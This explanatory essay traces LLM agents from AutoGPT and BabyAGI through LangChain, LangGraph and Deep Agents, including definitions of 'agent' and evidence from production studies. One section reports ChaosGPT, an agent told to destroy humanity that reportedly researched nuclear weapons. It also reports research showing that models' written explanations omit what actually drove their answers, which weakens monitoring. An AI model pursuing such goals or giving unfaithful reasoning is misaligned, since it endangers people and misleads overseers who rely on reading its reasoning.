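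Real agents don't fit these assumptions very well. A mistake stays in the record and can cause more mistakes, but an agent can also notice a mistake and fix it. If it repairs a share r of its failed steps, its success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. Repairing four out of five failures would raise the per-step rate from 95% to 99%, and the chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to 82%. The agents of 2023 seem to have been especially bad at this kind of recovery.

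### Chase's two explanations

Chase has given two different accounts of what went wrong. In Sequoia Capital's *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, a podcast episode from 2024, Chase blamed AutoGPT's design, which was "very general and very unconstrained". That made it exciting, but businesses wanted to automate specific jobs with specific rules. As in 2023, Chase thought that developers should specify more of the steps themselves to reduce cost and improve reliability. Chase expected models to get better at planning but doubted that a plain loop would ever be the best design.

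By 2026, Chase put more weight on the technology. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase said that AutoGPT had the right basic idea, a model running in a loop and deciding what to do, but that neither the models nor the harnesses were good enough. A harness is ready-made software that gives a model tools, planning aids, files and memory. Chase noticed that this had changed in mid-2025, when several successful products turned out to use the same simple loop, but was unsure whether the models had become good enough early or late that year.

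The two explanations are compatible. Fixed steps may have been the best way to use a weak model but less necessary with a strong one. In 2024, Chase was already saying that better planning and longer context windows would help general agents. But the explanations differ on whether AutoGPT's freedom was a flaw in itself. Each also suited what LangChain was promoting at the time, which was LangGraph for custom designs in 2024 and a general-purpose harness in 2026.

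The best test would be to run GPT-4 and a 2026 model in three setups: AutoGPT's original code, a modern harness and a workflow with fixed steps. If the new model did well in the original code, the main problem in 2023 was the model. If it did well only in the modern harness, the surrounding software was also a problem. If the fixed workflow still did clearly better with the new model, Chase's 2024 explanation would be more plausible. The tasks would need to include both business processes with strict rules and open-ended research, because the results could easily differ between them.

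The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) includes runs of different models in the same harness, and of the same model in different harnesses, on 165 GAIA questions. In one general-purpose harness, GPT-4.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Opus 4, on a high reasoning setting, scored 64.8%. In a second harness, GPT-4.1 scored 50.3%. In these runs, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Both harnesses date from long after AutoGPT, so the results don't show how much its own code held GPT-4 back. They do show that a general agent could answer at least half of these questions by 2025, which counts against the idea that generality alone was the problem. Chase's point about business rules is harder to test with GAIA, which marks only the final answer.

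### Plans that people can read

Autonomous agents also worried people. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that it was easy to imagine them becoming hard to control, although the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI. One user set up a version of AutoGPT called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It reportedly researched nuclear weapons and posted rude tweets about people. But BabyAGI refused to turn the world into paperclips, and Latent Space reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, noted this with approval.

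Some writers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, saw an advantage in this kind of agent. In April 2023, Seth Herd argued in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that such agents could speed up dangerous progress but might also be easier to align, because people could give them goals in English and read their reasoning. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini made a similar argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). The agents they describe store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary text and use a language model to reason from them. People can read and edit that text, which is much harder when a system's goals exist only in the numbers inside a neural network.

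Chen's birthday planner is a small example of the benefit. Its summary for the user mentioned going through earlier notes about the daughter, which explains why it then tried to open a file of her preferences. A user who read the summary before approving the command could have caught the mistake.

The main objection is that a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice. In May 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer. An agent's plan has some influence, because the software puts it back into the prompt for later steps, but the model could still be responding to something the plan leaves out. In late 2026, developers still read agents'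 reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

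## What developers came to mean by "agent"

AutoGPT and BabyAGI made "agent" a popular word among developers, but it had an older and much broader meaning in artificial intelligence. In *What is an agent?*, Andrew quotes the standard textbook by Russell and Norvig, which applies the word to anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, a definition that covers even a thermostat.

When Yao was developing ReAct, researchers mostly associated agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Yao recalled on Latent Space that people equated the two, and equated reinforcement learning with whatever game they were using, such as Go or an Atari game. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a policy acting in an environment. The policy is a rule π(aₜ | cₜ) that gives the probability of each action aₜ in the context cₜ. ReAct kept the policy and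 the environment, but its policy was a language model with a few examples in the prompt.

In April 2023, LangChain described an agent as a language model used as a reasoning engine and connected to tools and memory, and said the field had no standard terminology. Within the library, the word meant only the model that chose the actions, not the AgentExecutor loop around it. The broader description lists an agent's parts but doesn't specify what the model controls. A program that always runs one search and then asks the model for an answer can have all three parts, even though the model never chooses what to do.

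### Who decides the next step

In LangChain's *What is an agent?* (June 2024), Chase defined an agent more precisely as a system that uses a language model to "decide the control flow of an application", meaning which steps the program runs and in what order.

By this definition, an open loop is an agent because the model can answer immediately, search once, or read the results and search twice more. Chains are not agents because the code fixes the order of the steps. In a fixed retrieval sequence, for example, the model always writes a search query and then an answer based on the documents found.

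In a router, the model makes one choice, such as whether a message should go to billing or technical support, and fixed code does the rest. This fits Chase's definition of an agent, but Chase admitted that it isn't what people usually imagine. Chase therefore adopted the AI researcher Andrew Ng's suggestion to stop arguing about which systems are true agents and talk instead about how "agentic" they are.

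LangChain still used the 2024 definition two years later. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, combines it with a scale of six levels:

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Code | Nothing |
| Single model call | The output of one step |
| Chain | The output of several steps |
| Router | Also which step comes next |
| State machine | Also whether to repeat steps or finish |
| Autonomous agent | Also which steps are available, for example by writing new tools |

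The example for the top level is Voyager, a research system that learned skills in the game Minecraft, saved them and reused them. The levels are useful for comparing designs, but Chase didn't use their names consistently. A ReAct loop with a fixed set of tools is only a state machine on this scale, yet in the 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital he called AgentExecutor, which ran such loops, "basically this autonomous agent thing". LangChain had a commercial reason to like the scale. It makes software for coordinating, testing and monitoring agents, and it argued that more agentic systems need such software more.

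### Tools in a loop

In December 2024, *Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, proposed dividing "agentic systems" into workflows, in which code fixes the paths that the models and tools follow, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Routing is a workflow, even when a model chooses the route. One of Anthropic's examples is sorting customers' messages into general questions, refund requests and technical support.

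This boundary is blurry too. In one of Anthropic's workflows, one model call writes a draft and another criticises it, and the two steps repeat until the draft is good enough. A model can decide when to stop, so Chase would call this a state machine. In another workflow, a central model divides a job into subtasks that nobody specified in advance. Anthropic still classes both as workflows, presumably because a programmer has set the overall structure.

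Simon Willison, who had rebuilt the ReAct loop without LangChain in 2023, thought for years that the word "agent" was too loose to be useful. He complained in *Building effective agents*, a short post about Anthropic's article, that most people who used the word assumed everyone else shared their definition. He had collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. The problem dated back at least to 1994, when the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge reported a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed people who worked on agents.

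Willison dropped the objection in September 2025. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settles on defining an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The definition includes a goal because the loop has to stop at some point. Memory is not a separate requirement, because the record of earlier steps serves as short-term memory and a tool can provide long-term memory.

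The four definitions apply to Chase's three cases as follows:

| Program | Model with tools and memory (2023) | Model decides control flow (June 2024) | Model directs its own process (December 2024) | Tools in a loop (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retrieval sequence | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Router with one choice | Unclear | Barely | No | No |
| Open loop with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

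They all include the open loop, which is also the broadest of the three things people call ReAct. Willison was describing agreement only among people who build software with language models. Business people often use "agent" to mean a replacement for a human employee, which Willison considers science fiction. OpenAI has used the word for AI that works independently, for a ChatGPT feature that operates a web browser, and for a programming kit much closer to tools in a loop.

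### LangGraph and a refund request

LangChain's users had a more practical concern, which was how much to let the model decide. According to *LangChain's Second Birthday* (Chase, 2024), developers kept telling the company that its ready-made chains were too rigid and its ready-made agents too unreliable. LangChain first added more controls to AgentExecutor, then built LangGraph, in which the programmer defines the possible paths and decides where the model can choose.

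A LangGraph program consists of nodes, edges and state. Each node does some work and can be ordinary code, a single model call, a tool or a whole agent with its own loop, as Runkle and Chase (2026) explain in *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph*. The edges are the permitted moves from one node to another, and some apply only under certain conditions. The state is the information that the nodes read and update during a run.

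Suppose a shop wants to automate refunds, but wants a manager to approve any refund over $100. Its graph might look like this:

| Node | What happens | Possible next nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | A model decides whether the message is a refund request | Look up, Reply |
| Look up | Code searches for the order | Check, Ask |
| Ask | The program asks for a missing order number and waits | Look up |
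| Check | Code applies the time limit and the $100 rule | Pay, Approve, Reply |
| Approve | The program waits for the manager | Pay, Reply |
| Pay | Code issues the refund | Reply |
| Reply | A model writes to the customer | End |

If a customer wants $240 back for a lamp, the run goes through Classify, Look up and Check, then pauses at Approve. LangGraph saves the state, so nothing has to keep running overnight. When the manager approves the refund in the morning, the program loads the state and continues to Pay.

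The graph has no edge from Classify to Pay, so a persuasive customer can't talk the model into paying immediately. If the $100 rule were only an instruction in a prompt, and the model followed it 99% of the time, the model would break the rule about 100 times in 10,000 large refunds. But the graph handles only the cases someone thought of. It has no path for a customer who wants to exchange the lamp for two smaller ones.

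A ReAct-style loop can also be a graph, with one node for the model and one for the tools. If the model requests a tool, the run moves to the tool node and then back to the model. Otherwise, the run ends. LangGraph could therefore run a strict workflow, an open loop, or a mixture of the two.

### Chase's forecast and what happened

In the 2024 interview, Chase divided designs by whether they were simple or complicated, and general or made for a particular job. A plain loop is simple and general, and the refund graph is complicated and specific. Chase expected complicated but general designs, such as an all-purpose planning step, to disappear as AI companies trained those abilities into their models. But Chase thought the models would never include all the business rules and other specific kinds of planning.

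Chase doubted that plain loops would be efficient or reliable, even with better models. If one step must always follow another, asking a model what to do next wastes time and money, and the model may give the wrong answer. General agents were also still weak. The interviewer mentioned a coding agent from Princeton that could resolve 12.5% of the issues in a benchmark of real software issues. By late 2025, MiniMax's M2 scored 69.4% on a vetted subset of the same benchmark.

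In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Chase said the plain loop now "kind of works". Much of the task-specific detail that developers used to put in a LangGraph design was moving into the tools and written instructions. Chase thought this detail was as complex as before, but it was now in natural language, and the software around the model changed less from task to task.

The shop could now build its refund system as a single loop. The instructions would explain the returns policy, and the refund tool would block refunds over $100 without a manager's approval. The limit would be as strict as in the graph, because code would still enforce it. But the model could also work out what to do about the customer who wants two smaller lamps, if it had tools for exchanging goods.

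Chase's forecast about planning was mostly right, although LangChain still gives its general-purpose agents a planning tool rather than leaving planning entirely to the model. His doubt about loops was wrong for some open-ended work. LangChain built its first deep-research agent as a fixed LangGraph workflow, then replaced it with a freer loop. GPT Researcher, a popular open-source project, made the same change. Chase's argument still seems sound for processes with a required order, and he and Runkle continue to recommend graphs for them. Reliability remained a problem in 2026, and Chase thought long-running agents were best used to produce first drafts, such as code changes or reports, for a person to check.

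### LangChain 1.0 and Deep Agents

Chase said that LangGraph was popular but harder to learn, and that people were still enthusiastic about the original LangChain library. Version 1.0 of LangChain, released in October 2025, therefore centred on the tool-calling loop, which he said was "now synonymous with 'agents'". That meaning of "agent" is much closer to Willison's definition than to the control-flow definition that Ou repeated the following July.

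LangChain 1.0 runs on LangGraph, so an agent can save its state, recover from a failure and wait for human approval without the programmer defining a graph. It also introduced middleware, code that runs at set points in the agent's loop. For instance, middleware can shorten the conversation before it goes to the model, or stop a tool from running until someone approves it. Middleware was meant to give developers the control that the 2023 agents lacked.

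The loop alone was not enough for long tasks. LangChain's *In the Loop*, a series of posts by Chase, warns that a model calling tools in a loop can produce "shallow" agents. The success of Claude Code, Manus and OpenAI's Deep Research in mid-2025 prompted LangChain to build Deep Agents, a harness that adds several things to the loop:

- **A planning tool** lets the model write down and update its plan.
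- **A file system** holds material that would otherwise fill the context window. A long search result can go into a file, for example, and the model can read the parts it needs.
- **Compaction** replaces older messages with a summary when the context is nearly full. The harness can save the originals to a file in case the model needs them.
- **Subagents** do part of the work in separate contexts and return only their final response to the main agent.

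The plan and the external storage resemble those in BabyAGI and AutoGPT, but the models using them are much better. Even so, Chase described subagents that did a lot of work and then ended with something like "look at my work above", though the main agent couldn't see that work. LangChain had to write prompts telling each subagent to put everything important in its final response.

### The argument over graphs in 2026

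Developers gave these designs new names in 2026. In June, Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent OpenClaw, helped to popularise "loop engineering" by advising people to design loops that prompt their coding agents rather than prompt the agents themselves. Six weeks later, he asked on X whether everyone had moved on to graphs. The post had about 3.07 million views by 28 July, according to Huxiu's *Loop才火了六周，AI Coding为什么又开始谈Graph？* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate. The engineer Hamel Husain responded with an animation with the words "Stop it", published as an article announcing that loop engineering was dead and graph engineering had replaced it.

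Runkle and Chase argued that there was no real choice between loops and graphs, because a loop is a simple graph. They thought the main change was that agents had become reliable enough to serve as single nodes in a larger graph. One of their examples turns a Slack request into a proposed documentation change. Ordinary code handles the messages and tickets, single model calls classify the request and combine the results, and full agents do the writing. Huxiu similarly concluded that graphs connect loops rather than replace them.

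Dividing work among several agents can help or hurt, depending on the task, according to a July 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* reported by Huxiu. The study tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Compared with a single agent, teams did up to 80.8% better on financial tasks that could be divided up, but up to 70% worse on a planning task whose steps depended heavily on one another. All four team designs also did worse on SWE-bench Verified, by 1.3% to 12.8%. The study provides little evidence about graphs like the refund example, which use a model for only a couple of steps.

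Despite the debate, developers still use loops for open-ended work and graphs when they want specific steps to happen in a set order, and a single system can include both.

### What teams built in 2025

The accounts from LangChain come from a company with products to sell, but there is some independent evidence. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users, and surveyed developers of 86 agents in use or in pilot tests. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. For example, one agent helped clinicians get insurance approval by checking the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment was necessary, and then the risks. The model worked freely within each step but could not change the order. In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

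Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their own agent software, calling the models directly, and the other three used an outside framework such as LangChain. Some teams needed to connect the agent closely to their own systems, some had security rules against outside libraries, and some thought the loop was easy enough to write themselves. One had built its own version of ReAct. Anthropic had recommended in 2024 that developers start without a framework, because the extra layers can hide the prompts and make errors harder to find.

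In the survey, by contrast, 61% of respondents used a framework, and 25% used LangChain or LangGraph. The interviews began with large technology companies in the researchers' network, which can more easily write their own software, whereas the survey went out partly through AI courses and events. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates for the whole industry. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when the long-running loops that impressed Chase were only starting to spread, so structured workflows may have become somewhat less common since.

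LangChain was the most common framework in public agent projects. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,575 agent projects on GitHub and found LangChain in 105, LangGraph in 26, Microsoft's AutoGen in 22 and BabyAGI in three. It also found that LangChain made it easier for beginners to start but was among the hardest frameworks to maintain. LangChain users had made similar complaints about maintenance in 2023.

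Wang and colleagues also report that 96% of the most-starred quarter of projects used at least two frameworks. That would be about 378 projects, but the ten frameworks they studied appear only 199 times in the whole sample. Either the counts miss a lot of use or the 96% refers to a smaller group, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

### Money and downloads

In November 2026, LangChain raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, up from $1.25 billion a year earlier. CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company, led the round. *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company makes its money from LangSmith, its paid products for building, testing and monitoring agents, and plans to nearly double its staff to 850 by the end of 2027. LangSmith also works with agents built without LangChain's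 libraries, so the valuation does not directly measure how many people use those libraries.

Sequoia Capital's *“Goldilocks” Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* calls LangChain the "default framework" for agents, but Sequoia owns part of the company. Chase made and later revised his forecast about loops in interviews on Sequoia's podcast.

LangChain often cites its downloads, which are also weak evidence of its influence. In October 2025, Chase reported 80 million downloads a month and a community of "over a million developers", or about 80 downloads per developer each month. Much of the total probably comes from automated systems, which often reinstall a program's libraries every time they test or deploy it. The totals for different libraries also overlap. LangGraph had more than 65 million downloads a month in July 2026, but anyone who installs LangChain 1.0 gets LangGraph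 with it.

GitHub stars can be even more misleading. MetaGPT, a framework that organises agents like a software company, had 59,200 stars in the study by Wang and colleagues, but only 119 public projects depended on it, compared with about 272,000 for LangChain. The number of dependent projects is better evidence of use, although it includes tutorials and abandoned experiments. None of these figures measures LangChain's influence on people who stopped using it. A team that tried the library and then wrote its own loop, as Woolf's did at BuzzFeed, no longer adds to the downloads, even if LangChain shaped what the team built.
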